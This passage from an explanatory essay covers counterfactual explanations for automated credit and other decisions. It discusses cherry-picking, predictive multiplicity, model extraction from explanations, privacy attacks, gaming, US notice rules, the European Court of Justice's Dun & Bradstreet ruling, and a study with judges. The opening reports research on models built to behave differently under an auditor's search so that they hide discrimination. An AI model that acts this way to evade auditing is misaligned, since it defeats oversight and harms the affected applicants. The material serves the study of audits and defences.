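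They tried this with four search methods and two data sets. The first describes US communities, and the model predicts whether a community has violent crime. Communities with a mostly Black population were the disadvantaged group. With the method of Wachter and colleagues, the average change needed for a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for these communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would have seen almost no difference. With the alteration, the figure for the other communities fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of the original. With the other three methods, the alteration cut that figure by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5, though for one of them the groups already differed noticeably without it (49.6 against 42.6).

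The second data set contains German credit records, with women as the disadvantaged group. Here the alteration roughly halved the size of the change men needed. Slack and colleagues think the effect was weaker because the search could use only 7 facts, compared with 99 in the crime data. The manipulation hardly reduced accuracy. On the crime data, the manipulated models were right between 77.9% and 81.1% of the time, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model. On the credit data, some were slightly more accurate than the ordinary model.

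An auditor can defend against this. Adding random noise to the search's starting point cut the twentyfold advantage to 1.2 times, and the model trained to get round this defence was less accurate, at 75.3%. Letting the search use fewer facts also helped, as did using a network with a quarter of the parameters, though the smaller network's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. The attack assumes that the company knows which search method the auditor will use, which Slack and colleagues consider realistic because official tests are often public.

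Other kinds of explanation have the same weakness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which discriminatory models fooled two popular tools, SHAP and LIME, which score how much each fact contributed to a prediction.

### Picking a convenient explanation from an honest model

A company that can choose among the explanations an ordinary model provides doesn't need to rig the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines a cherry-picked explanation as one that does not come first under the company's own criterion for the best explanation. But the company can announce that criterion after seeing the results.

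They give the example of a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job who is refused a loan. If the best explanation is the one that changes the fewest facts, it is that she would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. A bank that wants to avoid giving this explanation can say that it uses straight-line distance on rescaled numbers. The best explanation is then that she would have got the loan with an income of €26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31. This changes three facts instead of two, but after rescaling, the small changes in income and age count for very little, while a change of gender counts in full. Researchers use both criteria, and neither would look suspicious to an auditor.

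Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could catch a provider that secretly avoided any explanation involving sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the code, the model and the stated criterion, which was to change as few facts as possible. In the first ten cases, every explanation was consistent with that criterion. In eight of the first 100 cases, the auditor could have caught the provider. The provider was easier to catch when the stated criterion was straight-line distance, because ties were rarer and the auditor could find better explanations that the provider had passed over.

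Measuring the general quality of the explanations was little help. In 25 of 100 comparisons, a search that could not change the sensitive facts found explanations with fewer changes, on average, than an unrestricted search. The method stops at the first answer it finds, so its results depend heavily on chance. If an auditor repeats the company's procedure and gets the same explanation, this shows only that the procedure can produce it. The company may have tried 50 other settings first without disclosing them.

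### When equally accurate models disagree

The bank chooses a model before it looks for an explanation, and that choice affects which explanations it can give. Several models can be almost equally accurate overall and still give different results for individual people. Suppose the bank could have used a second model, which divides income by 8,000 and years in the job by 4 and also requires a total of 6. An applicant with £40,000 and two years in the job scores 5.5, so the bank would still refuse the application, but £4,000 more income would be enough. Under the original model, the same raise brings the score to only 5.4, and the applicant would need a raise of £10,000 in total.

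This happens with real models too. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of the subject, reports that counterfactual explanations from one model often fail for others that are equally good. Sometimes the models disagree about the decision itself. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an earlier description of this as a "crisis of justifiability", since a refused applicant can fairly ask why the bank didn't use the equally accurate model that would have approved them. A counterfactual explanation doesn't answer that question, because it is based on the model the bank chose.

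One response is to look for a change that would lead to approval under every plausible model. In the example above, £10,000 more income works under both models. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) limits how much the applicant can be asked to change and, within that limit, looks for the change that does best under the least favourable model. Sometimes no change works under all the models, either because the change needed would exceed the limit or because no possible applicant would be approved under all of them. In the experiments, requiring a change to work under a more varied set of models could make success substantially less likely.

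Advice designed to remain valid after a lender updates its model also tends to be harder to follow. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) studied such advice on 39 data sets in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. It steered people towards the kinds of cases in which approval is most common, which usually means behaving like the majority. This left people with fewer options and widened the gaps between groups. Ganesh and colleagues argue that applicants shouldn't have to carry this burden alone. When a lender replaces its model, it can choose, from several equally accurate candidates, one under which more of its earlier advice still holds.

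### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to give the applicant several different explanations, as Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017. The applicant can then choose the most practical one without telling the bank anything about their life. But each additional explanation reveals more of the decision rule, so banks have a reason to offer only a few. The bank also still chooses which explanations to offer. Goethals and colleagues point out that DiCE, a popular program for producing varied explanations, lets its user specify which facts may change. If the bank doesn't include sex among those facts, none of the explanations will mention it, however many the applicant receives.

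Applicants could also have a say in the search, by stating what they can't change or by trying out changes themselves. The American company Credit Karma offers a simulator that shows how various changes would affect a credit score. Involving applicants avoids much of the guesswork, but letting them explore freely reveals even more of the decision rule. Applicants who state their limits give the bank more personal information, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can always say in advance which of their circumstances will matter.

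Barocas and colleagues think decision-makers should, at an absolute minimum, disclose how they select explanations. Goethals and colleagues likewise want the law to require disclosure of the method and its settings, at least until governments agree on standards. Disclosure is a small burden on the bank, but the audit experiment shows that it may achieve little if the bank can choose its method after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and industries settle the criteria in advance for each field, such as banking, and that fixed rules determine any random settings. This remedy seems the most promising because it removes the choice that makes cherry-picking possible. However, a uniform criterion cannot adapt to what individual applicants need, and a company that knows exactly how the auditor will search knows enough to build a model like those of Slack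 and colleagues.

Finally, the law could impose a duty of loyalty like the one that lawyers owe their clients. Barocas and colleagues think this is worth exploring, since applicants depend on an institution that may have its own reasons for recommending a particular course of action. Such a duty would forbid a bank from choosing an explanation to steer applicants toward the most profitable interest rate. The bank would still have to guess or ask what the applicant needs. The duty would also be awkward for the bank because its managers already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from higher rates. And to prove a breach, an applicant would have to find out which explanations the bank decided not to send.

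### Two explanations for the tenant reference

The assistant left a sentence about rent out of a tenant's reference and told the user that it would have included the sentence if the user had been the landlord and kept the payment records. Suppose it would also have included the sentence if the user had marked the claim as their belief, for example with "as far as I know". Both explanations can be true. From the first, the user learns that it matters who vouches for the payments, and may look for the landlord or pretend to be one. The second suggests that the assistant objected only to presenting the claim as established fact, which the user can fix in a few seconds without lying.

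The second explanation is more useful to most people, and adding five words seems a smaller change than becoming a landlord. But there is no agreed distance function for requests in ordinary prose, and the developer probably never decided which explanation the assistant should prefer. If the assistant tends to mention the landlord first, that tendency is a learned norm, and the user can't tell that there was another explanation.

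## How much of the decision rule the explanations reveal

A letter to one applicant reveals very little of a bank's decision rule, but a bank sends many letters, and applicants can compare them. If the rule is simple enough, a few explanations reveal all of it.

### Working back to a linear rule

Banks often use linear rules, such as the weighted sum in the loan example, because regulators want models that people can interpret, as Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. Suppose an applicant's total falls short of the pass mark by s, and fact k has the weight wₖ. The change in that fact alone that would make up the shortfall is

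Δₖ = s / wₖ

An applicant who knows Δₖ can rearrange this to get wₖ = s / Δₖ. The shortfall s is unknown, but that doesn't matter because multiplying all the weights and the pass mark by the same number changes no decisions. One explanation for each fact is therefore enough to determine the whole decision boundary.

In the loan example, the applicant with £40,000 and 2 years in the job needs either £10,000 more income or 2 more years. If the bank discloses both figures, the boundary must be

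(income − 40,000) / 10,000 + (years − 2) / 2 = 1

This simplifies to income/10,000 + years/2 = 6, which is exactly the bank's rule. The applicant can now predict the bank's decision about anyone.

Even if the bank mentions only income in its letters, two of them can reveal a straight-line boundary. Suppose a second applicant, with £30,000 and 4 years in the job, learns that £40,000 would have been enough. The two letters give two points on the boundary, £50,000 with 2 years and £40,000 with 4 years, and only one straight line passes through both.

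With Euclidean distance, one letter is enough to work out the rule. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes in the facts are proportional to their weights. If £10,000 of income counts as one year in the job when measuring distance, the nearest acceptable case is £48,000 and 2.4 years, an increase of £8,000 and 0.4 years. In common units the changes are 0.8 and 0.4, so £10,000 of income has twice the weight of a year in the job. This case lies on the boundary, so the threshold is 4.8 + 2.4/2 = 6. The same method would work with twenty facts.

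However, the applicant needs exact figures and the bank's exchange rate between income and years. If the bank rounded 0.4 years up to five months, the applicant would get income/10,000 + years/1.92 = 6.06, which is close but wrong.

Otto and colleagues prove that one exact explanation under Euclidean distance recovers any linear rule. Under the sum of absolute changes, someone who can choose which cases to submit normally needs one more explanation than there are facts. The sum of absolute changes, which gives shorter and more readable explanations, therefore also reveals less each time. Building a margin of known size into the advice doubles the number of cases someone has to submit.

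If the margin is unknown, a second counterfactual can locate the boundary. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, submit the changed case and ask what would turn the approval back into a refusal. For a linear rule, the two answers lie equally far from the boundary on opposite sides, so the point halfway between them is on it. Banks don't usually tell successful applicants what would have led to a refusal, but they would under the 2017 proposal to explain welcome decisions too.

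### Copying more complicated models

A decision tree tests one fact at a time, such as whether income exceeds £35,000. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to make a copy that provably agrees with the original tree on every possible case. A program submits a case from the middle of the range of possible cases and requests the nearest case with a different decision. The fact that changes, and the value at which it changes, reveal one of the tree's tests. The program splits the range at that value and repeats the process in each part until no part contains two different decisions. The method also works for random forests, which combine many trees. It requires a service that always finds the true nearest case and lets users restrict the search to part of the range, which is more than a bank would normally offer.

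For neural networks, the usual approach is to train a copy. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to do this with counterfactual explanations. They built networks that predicted people's incomes, criminal reoffending and credit card defaults. They submitted cases to each network and trained a second one on the decisions and explanations they got back. After 250 queries, the copy and the original agreed on about 90% or more of new cases. After 1,000 queries, agreement was 94% for incomes, 93% for reoffending and 98% for defaults. A copy of the income model trained on decisions alone, from more than 8,000 queries, reached only 81%. When the researchers assumed no knowledge of real cases and submitted random ones, 1,000 queries with explanations still gave about 85% agreement.

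In these experiments every case came with an explanation, whichever way the network had decided. Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, tested conditions closer to a bank's practice, using 100 refused and 100 approved cases, with explanations only for the refusals and no chance to ask for more. The copy made by the 2020 method agreed with a neural network 80% of the time on one data set and less than half the time on three others. The method fails because each explanation describes someone who would only just be approved, and the method treats this person as a typical successful applicant. The copy therefore approves similar people whom the original would refuse. When Zhao and colleagues gave the explanations less influence, agreement rose to between 70% and 91%.

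Zhao and colleagues point out that most cases lie far from the boundary and are easy to get right, so a copy of the decision rule may score well overall and still be wrong about borderline applicants, where errors matter most. They also note that a few explanations for refusals cannot determine a unique boundary, because several rules would fit them equally well.

In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) calculated how fast a copy can improve when the boundary is curved. The line to the nearest case still meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, so each explanation reveals a flat surface that touches the boundary at one point, and many such surfaces together approximate its shape. If the approved cases form a region without dents, the share of possible cases that the copy gets wrong shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d − 1)), where n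 is a large number of explanations and d is the number of facts. Doubling the number of explanations halves the error when there are 3 facts, but with 21 facts, halving it takes 1,024 times as many explanations. Trained copies do much better than this, presumably because the researchers test them on realistic cases, which are a small part of all possible cases.

### Trade secrets and the cost of protecting them

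A copy may have completely different weights from the original, so in that sense Wachter and colleagues were right that explanations don't convey a system's internal logic. But a competitor who wants to know whom the bank lends to needs only the decision rule, and a good copy provides most of it.

The experiments assume that someone can submit hundreds of invented cases, as the customers of a cloud service can, but a loan applicant gets one letter. Dissanayake and Dutta mention that applying for a credit card can itself lower a person's credit score. They also suggest that applicants could copy a model for a benign purpose, pooling what they know to estimate their chances before applying. Zhao and colleagues want outside auditors to use copies to check for discrimination.

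One possible defence is for companies to look for suspicious patterns of queries, but Aïvodji and colleagues expect this to fail because their attack needs few queries and can be spread over several accounts. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes hiding a statistical mark in the explanations so that the owner can test whether someone has used them to train a copy. The mark did not make the explanations worse in the experiments. However, watermarking doesn't prevent copying, and it doesn't help against a competitor who only uses the copy in-house.

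Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, tested differential privacy as a way to make copying harder. Differential privacy adds controlled random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. They applied it to the program that generates explanations for a house-price model. At the strongest setting, agreement between the copy and the original model after 1,000 queries fell from 80% to 72%. The suggested changes raised the model's probability of the desired outcome by 0.488 without noise but by only 0.055 with it, an increase that would leave most decisions unchanged. The changed cases also looked much less realistic. The defence is a poor trade-off because it makes the explanations nearly worthless and still allows a fairly good copy.

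Adding a little noise to the model itself reduced agreement to 76%, but this kind of noise can make the model less accurate. On a second data set, the strongest setting lowered accuracy from 94% to 85%.

### Other people's data

Explanations can also expose people other than the recipient. Some search methods use a real person from the data as the changed case. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved a 42-year-old nurse with an income of £46,000 and two earlier loans, who might be an actual customer. Anyone who recognises her from her age and job would then learn her income and loan history. Otto and colleagues describe earlier work on anonymising such cases, which gives up some explanation quality for more privacy. Constructing an artificial case, as the 2017 method does, avoids this problem.

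In another attack, called membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether someone's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data was treated for the same illness. *Cutpurse* (2026) cites research in which counterfactual explanations made this attack more effective, and privacy had to be weighed against the model's performance and the quality of its explanations. Copying a model adds to the risk, because attackers can use the copy to prepare further attacks on the data.

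### Gaming and real improvement

Gaming means changing a measured fact without changing what it stands for. Suppose a lender looks at savings because people who save tend to repay their loans, and it tells two applicants that they would have been approved with £5,000 more in savings. One puts aside £200 a month for just over two years and probably becomes a safer borrower. The other borrows £5,000 from a cousin, applies again, and returns the money a week later. The second applicant also reaches the required balance, but is no more likely to repay the loan than before.

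Barocas and colleagues regard gaming as a special case of the gap between facts in a model and actions in the world, in which the applicant makes the change in a way the lender did not have in mind. They argue that lenders can rule this out only by basing the model on facts that help cause the outcome. Lower monthly debt payments, for instance, leave a borrower more money for the new loan, however the payments were lowered. Many facts that predict repayment do not help cause it, so lenders that want accurate models will probably keep using facts that applicants can game.

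People can game a model without having a copy of it. The cousin needed only one letter to get the loan, so limiting the number of queries would not have prevented this, but asking for several months of bank statements might have. A vaguer letter would also have made gaming harder, but then the first applicant would not have known to save.

### When the decisive fact is only a claim

Little of the research on copying applies to learned norms in large language models. To recover the loan rule, the applicant had to know which facts counted and that the bank used a weighted sum of them. A request in ordinary prose has no fixed list of facts, and there is no reason to expect a learned norm to be a weighted sum. Someone who asks an assistant to explain twenty of its answers learns something about those twenty cases, but far too little to reproduce the model.

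Gaming, however, is a greater problem for the developer than for the bank. As in the tenant example, the decisive fact is often something the user asserts and the assistant can't check, such as their job or their intentions. A precise explanation then helps honest users, but dishonest users can also learn from it what to claim. The developer can accept this risk if a false claim would do little harm. If it could do serious harm, the developer has a good reason to keep the explanation general, or not to let an unverified claim decide the matter.

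Some explanations avoid the problem. A dishonest tenant gains nothing from learning that the assistant would have accepted the sentence if it had included "as far as I know", because those words weaken the letter's claim. If the norm is against presenting unchecked claims as fact, following the advice improves the letter, whatever the user's motives.

### Usefulness against secrecy

More useful explanations generally reveal more of the decision rule. Exact figures help applicants plan, but they also make it possible to calculate the rule. Offering a choice of explanations also makes the rule easier to copy, as Aïvodji and colleagues found when they increased the number of explanations per query. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, identifies the same conflict between giving users variety and showing attackers more of the decision boundary. Barocas and colleagues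 doubt that companies worried about trade secrets and gaming will let people explore changes freely. A US lender, by contrast, may give "length of residence" as a reason for refusal without saying that the applicant's residence was too short. This reveals almost nothing about the rule and hardly helps the applicant.

A bank with a simple rule may gain less from vague explanations than it expects. A determined competitor can collect enough letters to work out most of a linear rule, even from rounded figures, but a refused applicant has only one letter, so leaving out detail hurts the applicant more. If the bank is mainly worried about gaming, it would do better to check what applicants submit. It can also disclose the full rule to a court in confidence without making it public.

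## What recipients can do with such an explanation

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one later. US lenders must tell refused applicants what counted against them, which mainly serves understanding. The EU's highest court has ruled that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision, chiefly so that they can contest it. Most research on recourse is about getting a different decision.

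### What US lenders tell refused applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out what lenders must do to comply. A lender that refuses a complete application has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either state its principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Congress meant this partly to educate applicants. Barocas and colleagues quote a passage from the Act's legislative history in which applicants would learn, for example, that they had not lived in the area for long or had changed jobs too recently.

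The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the official interpretation of these rules. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. A lender must name the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of a car. The lender doesn't have to explain the connection, so an applicant can receive an accurate, lawful notice and still not understand why the reason mattered.

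The CFPB describes two ways to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either over applicants who only just passed or over all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results, and Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use these two.

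The applicant in the earlier loan example earns £40,000 and has been in the job for 2 years. That gives 4 points for income and 1 for time in the job, one short of the pass mark of 6. Suppose applicants who only just pass average 4.2 points for income and 1.8 for time in the job. The applicant is 0.2 points behind them on income and 0.8 behind on time in the job, so the bank would put time in the job first. If the bank instead compared the applicant with all applicants, and their averages were 5.5 and 1.5, the gaps would be 1.5 and 0.5, so it would put income first.

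Neither method is based on what would have been enough to get the loan. If £10,000 of income is treated as equal to one year of employment, the smallest change that brings approval is £10,000 more income, even when length of employment comes first in the comparison with successful applicants. Both can be true because the notice shows where the applicant was weakest compared with other people, while the counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have brought approval. They give the same answer when a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, because the lender must name that fact and nothing else would have changed the decision.

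Barocas and colleagues think a principal reason works more like a justification, because it respects a person's claim to know which factors dominated the decision. A counterfactual explanation respects their ability to act on what they learn. It also tends to be more precise. A typical notice says that income was insufficient for the amount requested, whereas a counterfactual explanation might say that $5,000 more in income would have been enough. But an applicant who receives only the counterfactual explanation may never learn that another factor weighed heavily against them in the model.

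This matters most when the lender discriminates. In another earlier example, the bank deducted a point from an applicant because of her ethnicity. She scored 5 for income, 1 for time in the job and −1 for ethnicity. Suppose applicants who just pass average 5, 1.2 and −0.2 on the same factors. She matches them on income but is 0.2 behind on time in the job and 0.8 behind on ethnicity. The bank would have to give ethnicity as a principal reason and so admit to breaking the law. Using a recourse method, it would only have told her to earn £10,000 more.

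A vague notice can therefore help an applicant understand a decision better than a precise counterfactual explanation can. But the applicant can rarely check that the lender has named the right factors, and a lender that discriminates has a strong incentive to name different ones.

### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB had begun to apply these rules to newer models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

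They were among 67 documents the CFPB withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's notice, which says that the withdrawal is not necessarily final but that the agency should not enforce the guidance or rely on it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in private lawsuits.

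The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it never depended on the circulars. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of which concerns the notices. One removes the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, meaning liability for a practice that disadvantages a protected group even if the lender didn't intend it. An applicant who learns from a notice that the bank marked her down for where she lives still has the same information as before, but she will probably find it harder to challenge the practice under federal lending law.

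### A refusal over €10 a month

In the leading European case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (European Court of Justice, 2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found that CK was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold further details. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. The company gave her nothing further, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the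 ruling, the city decided that the company had met its obligation.

CK challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the company owed her. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have had to show her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

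There was good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received, including her score, indicated that her credit was very good, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court observed that the right to information would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information. A counterfactual explanation would also be useless if it were based on incorrect information. One calculated from the method the company described to CK would not have helped her, because by that method she already had a good score and there was no refusal to explain.

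### What the European Court of Justice decided

The European Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's questions about the GDPR on 27 February 2025. It held that a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. This settled the argument over whether the GDPR contains such a right, which Wachter and colleagues had denied in 2017. Dun & Bradstreet also had to honor this right, although it was the phone operator that turned CK down. As NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* notes, the judges reaffirmed their earlier SCHUFA ruling, in which they treated calculating a credit score as an automated decision.

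The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. It must therefore explain the assessment that led to the refusal, including why the result differed from the one it gave her. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and show her which of her data the company used. The judges said its main purpose is to enable people to express their view of the decision and contest it.

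Handing over a complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does describing every step in detail, because most people could not follow either. But a company must still give an explanation when its system is complicated. The judges agreed with Wachter and colleagues that full technical disclosure does little for an ordinary person, but they did not conclude that the person has no right to know how the system reached its result.

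The judgment's support for counterfactual explanations is in paragraph 62. The judges wrote that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could, among other things, find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. They left that decision to the Vienna court, and did not say that such an explanation is always enough, even for credit scores, or that companies must provide one. The European Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), uses similarly cautious wording and is not binding. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary from CDBF, links the passage to the 2017 article and recommends the method.

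Paragraph 62 doesn't obviously fit with the rest of the judgment, because a single counterfactual explanation doesn't describe the procedure and need not mention all the data the company used. One way to reconcile the passages is to also require a list of the data and more than one variation. If CK learned that a different address would have changed the result but a different age would not, she would begin to see how the company had treated her data. The reference to "the extent to which a variation" would lead to a different result arguably supports this reading. A company that sends only one sentence about the smallest change would be taking a legal risk.

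The judges dealt separately with errors in the data. CK has a general right to see her personal data, so she can check whether the company has her date of birth wrong without any explanation of the decision. But a counterfactual explanation could show whether the error affected her score. If the correct date would have produced a good score, she has a strong case for a new assessment.

### Secret from the applicant, open to a court

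Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The European Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

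This changes the arrangement Wachter and colleagues proposed. The bank may still be able to keep its formula from applicants, but it has to show it to the authority or court that rules on its claim of secrecy. Someone with confidential access to the system could then also check a counterfactual explanation, which CK could not do herself.

However, this procedure begins only when a company objects to disclosing something, and a company that sends applicants a false explanation has no reason to object. The applicant would instead have to complain to the data protection authority, which has a general power under the GDPR to demand any information it needs, and the authority would have to be willing to investigate.

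Langenbucher and Bauer asked soon after the judgment whether it would make credit scoring more transparent. An early application of the judgment in Austria gives some grounds for both hope and doubt. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a ruling of 28 May 2025 by the Federal Administrative Court against a credit agency. The agency had told a person who asked about their data that it made no automated decisions, and later that it had no specific scores for them. The proceedings showed that the agency had sent companies scores for this person in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good creditworthiness.

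The agency also claimed trade secrecy, but despite repeated requests it never specified which information was secret or submitted it to the court. The court therefore rejected the argument and gave the agency four weeks to provide meaningful information about its scoring. According to PPC Land, the order does not specify what form the explanation must take. The person had complained in December 2018, almost six and a half years before the order. An explanation this late may help establish what the agency did wrong, but it is little use to someone who needed a contract at the time.

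### Decisions in which AI only assists

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, although the SCHUFA ruling extends this to scores that others rely on heavily. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) explains that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also applies when an AI system assists a human decision-maker, such as a judge. The person affected can ask for a meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. As with the GDPR, the purpose is to help people exercise their rights.

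CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could guide courts in interpreting Article 86, which concerns high-risk AI systems. If so, a counterfactual explanation might again be acceptable, but Article 86's phrase "main elements" sounds closer to principal reasons. The two can differ because the smallest change that would have altered a decision may involve a fact that counted for little. For instance, a small raise might have been enough to get a loan even though the applicant's main problem was a large debt.

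Under the AI Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. It also proposed changes to the GDPR, which included rewording the article on automated decisions and making it easier for organisations to refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data. The last change could affect people in CK's position, because she relied on the right of access.

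### Judges who set the explanations aside

When AI only assists, the human decision-maker may also receive an explanation, in the hope of helping them notice when the system is unreliable. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) tested this with eight sitting judges from two US states. The judges already used the Public Safety Assessment, which takes nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and past record. It rates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. A table then converts these ratings into a recommendation, ranging from release without conditions to detention.

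The researchers invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa. For each defendant, the judges read the facts and the recommendation, thought aloud, and decided on the conditions of release. They then saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise their decision. The researchers hoped that if a minor change greatly affected the recommendation, judges would trust the tool less or look more closely at whichever fact had made the difference.

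All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. They thought, for example, that a defendant with two missed court dates now had only one. When an explanation listed changes in both directions, some asked which list described the defendant. In a real hearing, a judge who made this mistake might detain someone because of a conviction that exists only in the explanation.

Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them. They said their job was to decide about the actual defendant, and nothing about that person had changed. One judge said the explanation would only make them more convinced that their first decision was right. The researchers had given the first four judges a short tutorial and comprehension questions. The other four also got a live presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. Nearly all of these judges could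 then explain correctly what a counterfactual explanation was, but still made no use of it. Only one judge described a use the researchers had hoped for, saying that a large jump in the recommendation after one small change would make them question the tool's calculations.

The judges saw no reason to consider the hypothetical defendants in the explanations, and Yacoby and colleagues doubt that a lack of statistical training was to blame. Judges are used to asking whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted more carefully, which is a question about what the defendant could have done differently. To show how the tool worked, the explanations instead described a defendant with a different past.

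A study of eight judges and invented cases can't show how judges in general would behave. The judges also had nothing to gain from a different recommendation, whereas a refused borrower wants the loan and so has good reason to consider how their own circumstances could be different. The study is therefore better evidence against using counterfactual explanations to help officials supervise an AI system than against giving them to applicants.

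It also shows why researchers should measure understanding carefully. The judges had answered basic questions about the explanations, then misread them when they had a case to decide. Asking people whether they find an explanation satisfying would be an even weaker test. Yacoby and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and others in which trust rose although the explanation didn't reflect how the system worked. A better test is to ask people to predict what the system will do in new cases. The applicant who wrongly concludes that any income above £35,000 guarantees a loan might be satisfied with the explanation, but would fail this test.

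### Understanding before recourse

Most methods described earlier for finding useful explanations aim at recourse, so they exclude changes that a person can't make. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that this gets the priorities wrong. They imagine a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of age. One true explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger. Another is that the bank would have approved it if the applicant had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. The applicant can act only on the second explanation, but it hides the main reason for the refusal.

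Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's main objection is that recourse shifts responsibility onto the person affected. They give the analogy of a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the building materials broke safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed fountains along the walls instead of keeping furniture and books there. The tenants could follow this advice in their next home, but the answer would be absurd because they need to know that the landlord and the developer were at fault. A bank that advises someone to reduce their debts similarly treats its model as fair.

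On this view, the tenants and the borrower need understanding. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe this as being able to answer important questions about what would happen in other circumstances and grasping what an outcome mainly depends on. The moon's gravity has some influence on an apple falling from a tree, but mentioning only the moon would not explain why the apple fell. The fall depends mainly on the earth's gravity and on the ripening that weakens the stem. Similarly, a borrower who is told something true about a minor factor may still understand almost nothing about why they were refused.

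When the aim is understanding, an explanation can report a change the recipient cannot make. Being ten years younger, for example, may be the right change to report, because it shows how the model treats age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh even allow combinations of facts that could never occur, as long as the developers trained the model in a way that allowed for them.

According to Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse helps people plan, because someone who knows how to reverse a decision can pursue long-term goals instead of passively accepting whatever a system decides. Recourse can also take account of what each person is willing to do. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer that knowing which possibilities are closed to them also helps people plan. This is true, but in their own example, if the 65-year-old hears only about age, they may conclude that there is no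 point in applying again, when paying off some debt and earning more would have been enough. An explanation of the main reason can therefore also mislead, by making a decision look more final than it is.

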